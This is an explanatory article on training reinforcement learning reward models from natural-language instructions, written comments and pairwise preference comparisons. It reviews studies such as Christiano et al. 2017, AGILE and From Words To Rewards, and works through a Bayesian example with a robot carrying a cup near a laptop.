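# Combining natural-language instruction and preference feedback to train reinforcement learning agents

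## What instructions and comparisons each tell a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent may control a video game character or a robot arm, or it may write text. At each step, it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed, to increase the reward over a whole attempt.

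Someone has to decide what a reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2021) describes two usual ways of specifying a task: a person writes the reward as a formula, or a person performs the task and the agent learns from the recording. Both take skill that the person may not have. A sports coach often cannot perform an athlete's routine but can still give useful feedback on it, and researchers have looked for ways to collect this kind of help, which takes less skill to give. One is an instruction, which tells the agent in words what to do. Another is a preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two attempts.

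Suppose a robot arm holding a cup of coffee receives the instruction "Put the cup on the table, beside the laptop." Two videos show the arm doing this, once quickly and close to the laptop, and once slowly and farther away from it. Each video shows a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions in all or part of one attempt. Nobody has a formula for how good each attempt was, so engineers train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of human judgment during training.

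Robotics researchers have used scenes like this for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a simulated person pushes a robot arm back on course when it carries coffee over a laptop. After four corrections, the robot learns to avoid the laptop.

### From a choice to a reward

Suppose the person picks the slow video. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

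P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the slow video has a reward of 2 and the quick one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose the slow video with probability 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the choices don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

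Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the computer searches for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the slow video and 1.31 if they chose the quick one. Each training step widens the reward gap in favour of the chosen video, in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that choice (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second). Surprising answers therefore change the reward model most, which is useful when people answer carefully but causes problems when they make mistakes.

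### What one choice leaves out

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) stress in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that a comparison provides at most one bit, even though the person has to watch two whole trajectories to make it. If the answer was already predictable with probability 0.73, the maximum is 0.84 bits.

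The cup-and-laptop scene in *Masked IRL* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe each moment, 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand and 7 for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. Singling out one of 19 equally likely candidates takes about 4.2 bits. A comparison gives at most one bit, so this would take at least five comparisons, even if every answer were perfectly informative. A sentence such as "Carry the cup upright" points to the rotation numbers straight away.

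The deeper trouble is that a choice does not record what mattered. Score the two videos from 1 to 3 for speed and for distance from the laptop: the quick one gets 3 and 1, the slow one 1 and 3. A reward model that gives half a point per unit of distance, and ignores speed, assigns 1.5 to the slow video and 0.5 to the quick one. A reward model that takes away half a point per unit of speed, and ignores the laptop, assigns −0.5 and −1.5. The difference is 1 both times, so both models predict the choice with probability 0.73 and have exactly the same loss. Now the agent discovers a third way, quick and wide, with 3 for speed and 3 for distance. The distance model rates it as highly as the slow video, while the speed model rates it as badly as the quick one. Only further evidence can settle which is right, and if the training videos always pair slowness with distance, more of the same comparisons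 will not help. (When the reward model settles on a feature that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, that feature is a spurious cue.)

Demonstrations have the same gap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person is busy keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the distance was unimportant or the person failed to control it.

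The person answering may also find it hard to choose. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which one the person should prefer overall. Different people may choose differently, which splits the vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means the two trajectories have equal rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, that the raters may not have been paying attention to the difference. Its analysis finds that comparisons alone do not separate the effects of reward and attention. An even vote on the cup videos could therefore mean that the laptop's safety is worth exactly the time lost, or that nobody noticed the laptop.

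### What an instruction leaves open

An instruction specifies the task much better than comparisons do. Saying "beside the laptop" takes less effort than conveying it through comparisons between random arm movements. But both videos end with the cup beside the laptop, so the instruction doesn't help in choosing between them.

The robot benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) builds this separation into its scoring. One task is "Put the white mug on the left plate", with a preference that the robot pick the mug up by its handle. The benchmark scores the placement and the grasp separately, and the grasp counts only if the placement succeeded. A harder version replaces the explicit preference with a remark that the mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch. People often leave such preferences unstated because another person would infer them.

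An instruction can also leave it unclear when the robot has finished. For example, a cup may or may not count as "on the table" while the gripper still holds it. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) trained rewards from commands such as "move the cup to the bed", and found that a common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Even a single preposition can be ambiguous. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) defines "above" as in the square immediately above, a choice it describes as arbitrary, so a block in the top right corner of a grid is not "above" one in the bottom left.

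The agent must also connect the words to things it can observe, which researchers call grounding. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of "Jump over the snake". The system must connect "snake" to the right pixels and "jump" to the right action, and infer the walk towards the snake, which the sentence omits. Grounding is still a problem in robot benchmarks. *ARS* (2026), which presents a system that computes rewards for robots, had to add clarifications to four benchmark tasks. One instruction used "left" and "right" without saying from whose viewpoint. In the other three, the object names were hard to match to the packages in view, and even people could struggle at 256 by 256 pixels.

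Large pretrained networks still have this problem. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a test of one such model, π0.5, that varied the wording of the instruction while keeping the target object in the same place. When told to "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random without targeting the apple. Paraphrases and over-detailed instructions also affected its performance. This was a small test on one task, run by the developers of a competing system, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. A likely contributing cause is that the language in robot-training data is much narrower and more repetitive than the language people use, as *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports.

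### Five kinds of language

People give a learning agent instructions and other kinds of language, and each kind supports a different inference about the reward.

| Kind | Example for the cup | What it is about | Does it express a preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the cup on the table, beside the laptop." | The task, before or during an attempt | It sets a goal but may not rank the ways of reaching it |
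| Description | "The arm moves slowly and swings wide." | What happened in an attempt, or how two attempts differ | No |
| Stated reason | "The slow one, because it stays clear of the laptop." | A choice between two attempts | Yes, with the ground for it |
| Comparative remark | "Stay farther from the laptop." | One attempt, and how the next should differ | Yes |
| Preference axis | "Care around electronics" | A quality along which to compare two attempts | Only together with a choice |

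The same words can be a description or a comparative remark, depending on how they are used. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of trajectories with sentences on how the second differed from the first. In that data, "move faster" is a correct description whenever the second trajectory is faster, even if users want the robot to slow down. When a user watches the robot and tells it to "move faster", the words are a comparative remark and express a preference. A system that confused the two uses would learn to treat whatever its data described as preferred.

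Descriptions can still help training. Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers three-second clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and collected 6,870 short texts, phrased as instructions. They trained a network to predict whether a text matched the actions in a clip, and used its output as extra reward on 15 tasks. After 500,000 steps, the agents had completed about 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 with the game's own reward alone. But besides the text, the network received only the fraction of time spent on each action, not the picture. In the cup scene, a reward of that type could favour moving left but could not depend on how near the laptop was.

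### Two separate lines of work

Learning from comparisons is older than deep learning, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work at a practical scale. Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model; the system sent a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, to compare; and the reward model trained on the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The person could also declare a tie or decline to compare. To allow for mistakes, the reward model included a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

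On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 answers and the results were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The human-feedback curves are single runs, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between the curves mean little. More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour. That task had no true reward to compare with, and it is unclear how anyone would write a formula for one.

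In this experiment, the human raters received written guidance on what counted as good behaviour in each task, but the agent did not. For the four-legged "Ant", the guidance made standing upright the first priority, and human feedback clearly beat artificial feedback computed from the true reward, apparently because of that instruction. For the racing game Enduro, one set of guidance told raters to favour passing other cars and another told them to favour staying level. Because the agent had no access to either text, changing the goal required new comparisons (roughly 1,300 for staying level) and another round of training.

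The second line of work uses instructions to define the reward. By 2019 there was enough of this work for *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) to treat it as a separate topic. Jan Leike, who had worked on the comparison study, also worked on AGILE, a method that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its reward model takes an instruction and a state and estimates the probability that the state fulfils the instruction. The positive examples are instructions paired with finished goal states. The negative examples are states the agent visits, so as the agent improves, more successful states are mislabelled as failures. To reduce this error, AGILE ranks the agent's states by the reward model's estimate and, in the best setting, discards the top 75%.

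AGILE agents moved blocks on a grid under 990 possible instructions and succeeded 99.5% of the time. They did equally well on instructions held back from training. The best performance took more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 the agents succeeded 60% of the time. In a vaguer task, the agents had to arrange blocks in shapes such as a circle or an L. People judged 200 final states by eye and accepted 58%. The agents succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks and 24% with eight, when blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

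Fu and colleagues learned from demonstrations instead of goal states. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning, tries to find a reward function, shared across many commands, that makes the demonstrated routes close to optimal. In simulated houses absent from training, an exact planner using the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, against 8.5% for a policy that copied the best actions (behavioural cloning). That supports their argument for learning the goal of a command and working out the route when the command is given. However, the planner had a full map of the house. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm replaced the planner, success fell to 8.0%, or to 14.9% with an additional reward that also required the map.

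Neither method made much use of the language or judgment of ordinary people. The grid instructions were strings from a formal grammar, and the house commands followed the templates "go to X" and "move X to Y". The demonstrations in the houses came from a planner that maximised a reward for completing the task, so they contained no information about how people would want it done. If the goal states showed only where the cup should end up, AGILE would also give more reward to the wrong cup video, the quick pass close to the laptop. It rewards the agent for every step spent in a goal state, so in its 30-step episodes an agent that arrives at step 10 and stays there collects about twice the reward of one that arrives at step 20. A person could correct this with a few comparisons, but AGILE could not take comparisons as input, just as the 2017 system could not take the instruction. Later reward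 models took in the instruction and learned from people's judgments.

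## Choosing what to ask people for

A team training such a reward model first has to decide what to ask people. It can show them two attempts and ask which is better, or show them one and ask for a written comment. The comment may judge part of the attempt ("the last turn was too close to the laptop") or suggest something the agent has not tried ("go around the back"). The team can also ask for both a choice and a comment, but this makes every session longer.

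### What an answer costs

Comparisons are quick and take little skill. In the 2017 backflip experiment, each answer took less than four seconds on average. Comparisons are also generally easier to give than ratings, and less prone to bias and inconsistency, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But the two attempts have to be similar enough to compare, and a single reward function may require thousands of answers, according to *Masked IRL*. At four seconds each, 5,000 answers take about five and a half hours. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that each answer provides more information when people also grade the difference, for example as slight or large.

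Writing a comment takes longer than making a comparison. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs about 26 seconds to type a 17-word comment, enough time for six quick comparisons, and that doesn't include time spent thinking. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups descriptions with demonstrations as the most mentally demanding kinds of feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes text as more informative than a one-bit label and easier to provide than a full demonstration. That paper studies language models, whose users already write plenty of criticism, whereas a team with a new robot has to collect comments from scratch.

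Comparisons are less physically demanding than demonstrations, but may not be easier in other ways. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares scores on a standard workload questionnaire from 12 people who answered comparisons about a robot carrying coffee and 12 others who physically guided a robot arm in an earlier study. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Workload scores excluding physical demand were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

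### Comments against comparisons

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tests written comments most directly. Its agent crosses a 5-by-10 grid in ten moves, each to the right or up. The agent should follow a grey path that only the participants can see. Pictures of household objects, such as a clock and a sofa, lie on the grid as landmarks.

In each round, the participant looks at the agent's latest route and types a comment. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the comment, the squares the agent visited and the names and positions of the objects. It first works out whether the comment judges a past move or suggests a new one, since "to the left of the lamp is good" could do either. Then it lists the squares that the comment refers to and labels each one 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). The labels update a separate estimate for each square:

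estimated reward = (0.5 + number of 1s) / (1 + number of labels)

A square starts at 0.5, and a single label moves it to 0.75 or 0.25. The agent then computes exactly which route has the highest total, so differences in the results come from the feedback and not from how well the agent trained.

In the comparison condition, participants picked the better of two routes, and their choice set the labels for every square where the routes differed. Another group wrote comments that the system reduced to one positive or negative score for the whole route. The 26 participants, mostly university students, each worked in two conditions, with four rounds of feedback per run. The researchers also simulated two kinds of perfect feedback.

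| Feedback | Runs | Runs that matched the path exactly after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with writing guidelines | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments, no guidelines | 45 | 0% |
| Comparisons | 56 | 0% |
| Comments reduced to one score | 41 | 0% |
| Correct label for every visited square | Simulated | 25.0% |
| Correct score for the whole route | Simulated | 0% |

The 0% for comparisons is only slightly below the best that four comparisons could achieve if every route were equally likely to be the target. Ten moves with two options each allow up to 1,024 routes, or fewer where the edge of the grid blocks a move. Four comparisons have only 16 possible sets of answers, so they can lead the agent to at most 16 different routes. Even with ideal comparisons, the agent would find the target 1.6% of the time if there were 1,024 routes and 4% of the time if there were 400.

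Comments with guidelines still did best when error was measured by counting wrong steps, which is a fairer measure. The first comment cut the error by 42%, and after four comments it was about a third of its starting value, significantly lower than with comparisons (p = 0.0024). Comments without guidelines were not significantly better than comparisons (p = 0.55). These p-values are probably too low, because the tests treat the 193 runs as independent even though only 26 people produced them.

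After one round, guided comments beat simulated labels that were correct for every square the agent had visited. Unlike these labels, a comment can refer to a square the agent has never visited. By round four, the simulated labels were ahead, but not significantly.

Of the labels that GPT-4o derived from guided comments, 70.6% were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels derived from comparisons. A comparison gives credit to all the distinct squares on the preferred route, including those that are off the path.

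### Why the guidelines mattered

Without guidelines, participants often wrote things that GPT-4o could not use. One told the agent to "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the prompt didn't include the path or the star, and finding them was the whole task. Another wrote "Retract to your first attempt", but GPT-4o had not seen that attempt. A third wrote "go up more on the right", which describes a movement, but the reward model scores squares.

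The guidelines ruled out all three by asking participants to judge each route on its own, leave out the star and the grey path, and avoid directions such as "turn right later". Participants were asked instead to say which steps, or which places near the furniture, were good or bad. In the same room where the star comment had failed, a participant with guidelines approved steps 1 and 2 and added "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." Comments written with the guidelines contained more that the system could use, though they were about the same length (17.3 words on average, against 17.5 without guidelines).

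Using a stronger language model did not make up for a lack of guidelines. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran the stored comments through six other models. The best of them, GPT-4.5, matched the path in 8.8% of runs without guidelines, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 reached 9.8% with them. No model can locate a star from a prompt that omits its position, though newer models may guess better than either of these.

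Some of the remaining errors are easy to catch by comparing labels from several language models. When five models interpreted the same comments, 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced. The researchers suggest keeping only the labels that most models agree on, but they did not train an agent on labels filtered this way.

Comparisons need guidelines too, because people can understand "which is better?" in different ways. If a video stops before the cup reaches the table, one person may judge what the arm achieved in the clip, while another judges whether it made good decisions. The usual reward model assumes that people add up the reward within the clip. An alternative assumes that they judge by regret, which is how far each move fell short of the best one available. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing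 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people one of these rules in a simple delivery game, with ten people per group. Each trained group's choices then fitted the rule it had learned better than an untrained group's choices did.

The training had mixed results. Rewards learned from the regret group produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the untrained group, but the group taught to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results. The effect disappeared when people learned the regret rule in one game and applied it in another, which the researchers suspect was because the participants were tired. Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people, and it had a significant effect in some settings.

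### Does the result hold outside the grid?

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried two harder environments. In the first, Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints must move its fingertip to a target. The commenter could use coloured circles and a timestamp to refer to places and moments. Ten comments raised the reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, the agent at first kept repeating a movement with its arm fully bent. The true reward still worked better than either kind of feedback. One of the researchers gave all the human feedback, for three target positions. Someone who knows the system presumably writes more usable comments than a newcomer.

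In the other environment, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front face showed an orange X. Ten comments were enough, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on a formula that rewarded each correct square got stuck with three of the five squares orange. One of the researchers again wrote the comments, and all ten stated the goal, for example "The goal is to have an orange X". The comments therefore gave the agent an instruction that the comparison agent never received. This result is good evidence for telling an agent what to do, but weak evidence that criticising its attempts teaches it more than comparing them.

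The method also needs preparation that a comparison interface does not. Someone has to write a prompt for each environment, and the scene must contain things that both the person and the language model can name. People have more to refer to when a table has a laptop on it, for example, than when it is bare.

The biggest gap is that this experiment doesn't show whether a minute of writing comments is more useful than a minute of comparing routes. The conditions had equal numbers of rounds, but not necessarily equal minutes. Each participant stopped after eight rooms or 30 minutes, whichever came first, and the paper does not report how long a round took. Four guided comments come to about 69 words, or 104 seconds of typing at 40 words a minute. At the pace of the backflip experiment, a person could make 26 comparisons in that time. In principle, ten perfectly informative comparisons are enough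 to single out one route among 1,024. Real answers are less informative, and two routes on a cluttered grid take longer to compare than two short clips, so comments might still be more useful per minute.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Some of the advantage of comments may come from their being specific rather than from their being in language. In the gridworld, simulated labels for single squares led to less than half as much error as a simulated score for the whole route. Both kinds of feedback were perfectly accurate, so the difference came from how precisely they located what was good or bad.

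In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, of which six had walking, running or swimming bodies, three had cars and one had a robot arm. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" and comparisons between descriptions. For the descriptions, which contained no words, an algorithm grouped similar moments from the recordings and gave each group its average true reward. They trained each reward model on up to 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback.

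All six kinds of feedback could train useful reward models, and comparisons were not consistently the best. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched expert agents trained on the true reward, but in others, including the four-legged Ant, they fell well short. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

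One likely reason is that a description covers a set of similar moments, while a rating covers up to 50 steps in a row, some good and some bad. But a person could not supply these descriptions, because they would have to score thousands of combinations of joint angles and movements. With fewer labels, performance fell less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions. That test may be unfair to descriptions, because the moments were still grouped using the full dataset. The study supports collecting precise feedback, but it can't show that written comments are better than comparisons.

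It also shows that a reward model that closely tracks the true reward does not necessarily produce a good agent. In Ant, the learned rewards tracked the true reward well but the agents still underperformed, while some Humanoid agents came close to expert level with rewards that tracked it poorly. Checking the reward model alone can therefore mislead a team choosing between kinds of feedback, so the team has to train agents to find out which kind works.

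Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of their reward models, and in a second version gave more weight to the more certain models. For the running HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. For Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone, but corrections, the weakest kind there, made combinations worse. Adding a second kind of feedback can make the agent worse if that feedback is poor and the system gives it equal weight.

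### Which to ask for

The choice depends on how much an agent learns from each answer relative to the time the answer takes. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a baseline method in which a robot weighs the expected gain from each kind of query against its cost. A team can do something similar by timing a small batch of comments and a small batch of comparisons, training an agent on each, and comparing the agents' improvement per minute of human work.

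Written feedback is worth asking for when people can name what they want and the agent has not yet come close to it. Two failed attempts at an orange X look about equally bad, so choosing between them teaches the agent very little, while one sentence states the goal. If that sentence would be the same every time, it belongs in the instruction, where people need to write it only once. Written comments on each attempt make sense when the problem changes between attempts and the scene has landmarks. People writing these comments should have guidelines, which the team can draft after reading a first batch of unusable comments.

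Comparisons suffice when people can see quality more easily than they can describe it, as with the backflip. They also suit large groups of raters, because comparing takes less skill and the answers can be used without a prompt to interpret them. For comparisons to be useful, the agent should already produce attempts that differ in ways people care about.

When people care about several things at once, it makes sense to ask for both instructions and comparisons. "Stay away from the laptop" specifies what matters, but not how much time the robot should give up for a few more centimetres of distance, which comparisons can settle. The team can make the verbal part optional, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does with the stated reason for each comparison. Torne and colleagues ask for a choice along each named quality, so each pair requires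 several answers.

The robot can also provide the language. In some rounds of the coffee study by Merker and colleagues, people first got a sentence naming the quality the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from the laptop. With that sentence, the robot learned the intended reward better, and people found the questions easier and reported less workload. The researchers always supplied the correct quality, so the study does not show what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

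Such a sentence can make results worse if it is kept for too many questions. In simulations with one uncertain quality, the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers concerned only the named quality, so they didn't show how much it should count relative to the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named quality over the rest. The researchers suggest widening the question as the robot learns, but have not tested this with people.

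If a team collects both written feedback and comparisons, it probably makes sense to collect the written feedback first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations first and then choosing the most informative comparisons as it would in the reverse order. The proof does not cover written feedback, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a robot that has already learned that the laptop matters can choose pairs of videos that differ in how close the cup comes to it.

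## Combining words and choices in one estimate of the reward

Suppose a person has told the robot "Be careful near the laptop" and has also picked one of the two cup videos. The robot can use Bayesian inference to estimate a single reward from both. It starts with a list of candidate rewards and shifts probability towards those under which the person's instruction and choice are likely. A vague instruction or choice is about equally likely under every candidate, so it changes the probabilities very little. Averaging two reward models, one trained on the instruction and one on the choice, would give a vague one as much influence as a clear one.

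### Treating every answer as a choice

To do this, the robot needs the probability of each answer under each candidate reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat each answer as a choice from a set of options, in which the person usually picks an option with a high reward but sometimes makes a mistake:

P(c | r) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

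Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward, and the sum runs over every available option c′. β measures how reliably people choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. With two videos and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

A reward function scores trajectories rather than sentences, so Jeon and colleagues map each sentence to the trajectories that fit it and use their average reward. The robot can also learn from what the person could have said but didn't. A robot that never moves would satisfy "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it so. The same reasoning works without words. When someone switches a robot off instead of letting it carry on, the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a lower reward than stopping. The kind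 of feedback can also be informative, since a person who uses the off switch could have spoken instead.

Once each answer has a probability, a single calculation can combine them:

P(r | sentence, choice) ∝ P(r) × P(sentence | r) × P(choice | r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability that candidate r is the true reward before any answers are given. Each of the other two factors is a likelihood, the probability of one answer if r were the true reward. The sign ∝ means that the products for all candidates must still be divided by their total to give the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the answers are independent given the reward, meaning that hearing the sentence would not help someone who already knew the true reward to predict the choice.

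### The cup example in numbers

This example has three candidate rewards. "Speed" rewards only the speed score, "safety" rewards only the distance from the laptop, and "both" is the average of the two. The quick video scored 3 for speed and 1 for distance, and the slow one scored 1 and 3. The slow video is therefore 2 points worse under "speed", 2 points better under "safety" and equally good under "both". With β = 1, this gives the likelihoods in the third row of the table. The likelihoods of the sentence are based on the assumption that someone who cares only about safety is six times as likely to say it as someone who cares only about speed.

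| | Speed | Safety | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of "Be careful near the laptop" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of choosing the slow, wide path | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Posterior after the sentence and the slow path | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Posterior after the sentence and the quick path | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

If the person picks the slow path, the products of the likelihoods are 0.012, 0.529 and 0.150. Dividing each by their total, 0.691, gives the posterior. The probability of "safety" is then 0.77, higher than the 0.60 from the sentence alone or the 0.59 from the choice alone.

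If the person picks the quick path, the sentence and the choice conflict. "Both" is now the most probable candidate, although neither answer alone would make it so, because it is the only one under which both answers are reasonably likely. Someone who cares about time and safety might ask for care and still find the slow video too slow. The robot's uncertainty is now 1.51 bits, up from 1.30 after the sentence alone and close to the 1.58 it started with, so this would be a good time to ask another question.

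The calculation goes wrong when one misunderstanding causes both answers. Suppose the camera angle makes the quick path look as if it almost touches the laptop, so the person asks the robot to be careful and also rejects the quick video. Multiplying the likelihoods counts this one mistake as two pieces of evidence, and "safety" reaches 0.77. If the person says the sentence three times and the robot treats each repetition as new evidence, "safety" rises from 0.60 to 0.89, although the person has added no information.

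The correct second factor is the probability of the choice given both the reward and the sentence. If the camera angle explains both answers, this probability is nearly the same for every candidate and "safety" stays close to 0.60. Teams rarely know this probability. They can reduce β for answers that are likely to share a cause, but the robot will then learn more slowly when the answers are independent.

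### Where the likelihood of a sentence comes from

The cup example assumed the likelihoods of the sentence, but a working system has to get them from what people actually write. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, start with sentiment, a score for how positive or negative the wording is. Their system then works out which features the sentiment refers to and looks for reward weights that explain it:

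sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w lists the value of each feature, and f records how much the message is about each feature. "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13 and is about blue squares. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner. "Keep it up excellent" is about whatever the learner has just collected.

With the settings in this study, each message strongly affects the estimates. Each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, while the noise has a variance of only 0.5. A single +13 message about blue squares therefore raises their estimated value to 12.7. Praise is less precise. If the learner had collected equal numbers of two kinds of object, praise with a sentiment of +17 would raise the estimated value of each kind to about 16.3, even if one of them was worthless.

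The researchers tested this in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, and then a teacher, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages. Across 104 pairs of people, teachers judged what the learner had done in 63% of rounds, described which objects were good in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in only 6%.

Another 148 people then each taught one of three artificial learners. The basic sentiment learner achieved 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier messages achieved 35.0%. A third learner, which added two assumptions about how people speak, reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners. Unlike the artificial learners, the human learners had also seen their scores. The third learner treated a neutral phrase such as "pink circles" as a recommendation. It also assumed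 that features a message leaves out are not useful, and lowered their value. This second assumption could cause trouble outside the game, because a person who talks about the laptop still wants the robot to keep the cup upright.

A sentence also leaves open how widely it applies. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions with descriptions in a game about picking mushrooms. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms to pick, and is no help in a patch where that mushroom doesn't grow. A description gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. (Descriptions in this sense do express a preference, unlike descriptions of what happened in an attempt.)

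Which kind of sentence serves the learner better depends on how long it will act alone. If the learner will visit H patches, including the current one, the value of a sentence is:

(1/H) × reward in the current patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

When H is 1, only the current patch matters, and instructions earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75, in simulations covering all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms. As H increased, descriptions came to earn more than instructions. For the robot, "Put the cup beside the laptop" determines where one cup goes, while "Spills near electronics are very bad" is useful on every later trip.

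People followed much the same pattern. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. A learner can use this habit to judge how broadly a sentence applies. A learner that inferred the number of patches together with the reward earned an average of 0.94 on future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took each sentence literally. Learners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. The advice also helped learners that then practised by themselves. Over 25 choices, the learner that inferred the number of patches lost 9.55 points relative to the best possible choices, while a learner with no advice lost 12.14. However, participants chose their advice from menus, so the experiment didn't test the harder problem of interpreting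 free-form speech.

Ordinary requests often tell the listener what to do now and hint at a lasting preference. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" may like that airline in general, or may simply be naming the airline to pick out one flight on the screen. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, include both possibilities in the likelihood:

P(sentence | r) = α × P(sentence as a request for the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(sentence as a description of r)

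The formula adds the two interpretations instead of multiplying them because the person has given only one piece of evidence. The researchers set α to 0.5. Interpreting the words as a request depends on the context. If the JetBlue flight was also the most expensive option, the choice suggests that the person may not mind paying more, but the wording suggests that the airline mattered.

To collect sentences, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One worker had randomly assigned preferences over eight flight features and had to get a partner to book the right flights. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. In the test, the system had to choose the best flight from three options it had not seen before, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

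| How the system interprets sentences | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only as requests for a flight | 52.8% |
| Only as descriptions of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The combination was significantly better than either interpretation alone, but only 1.3 percentage points better than treating everything as a description. Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%. Picking the better interpretation in each round with hindsight would have given 62.9%, so there is room for improvement. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so the sentences were probably clearer than usual.

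Lin and colleagues also noticed that people tended to repeat the same strong preferences each round, while each requested flight provided new information about all eight features. The system may therefore overcount the repeated preferences in practice, because it multiplies the evidence from successive rounds as if it were independent.

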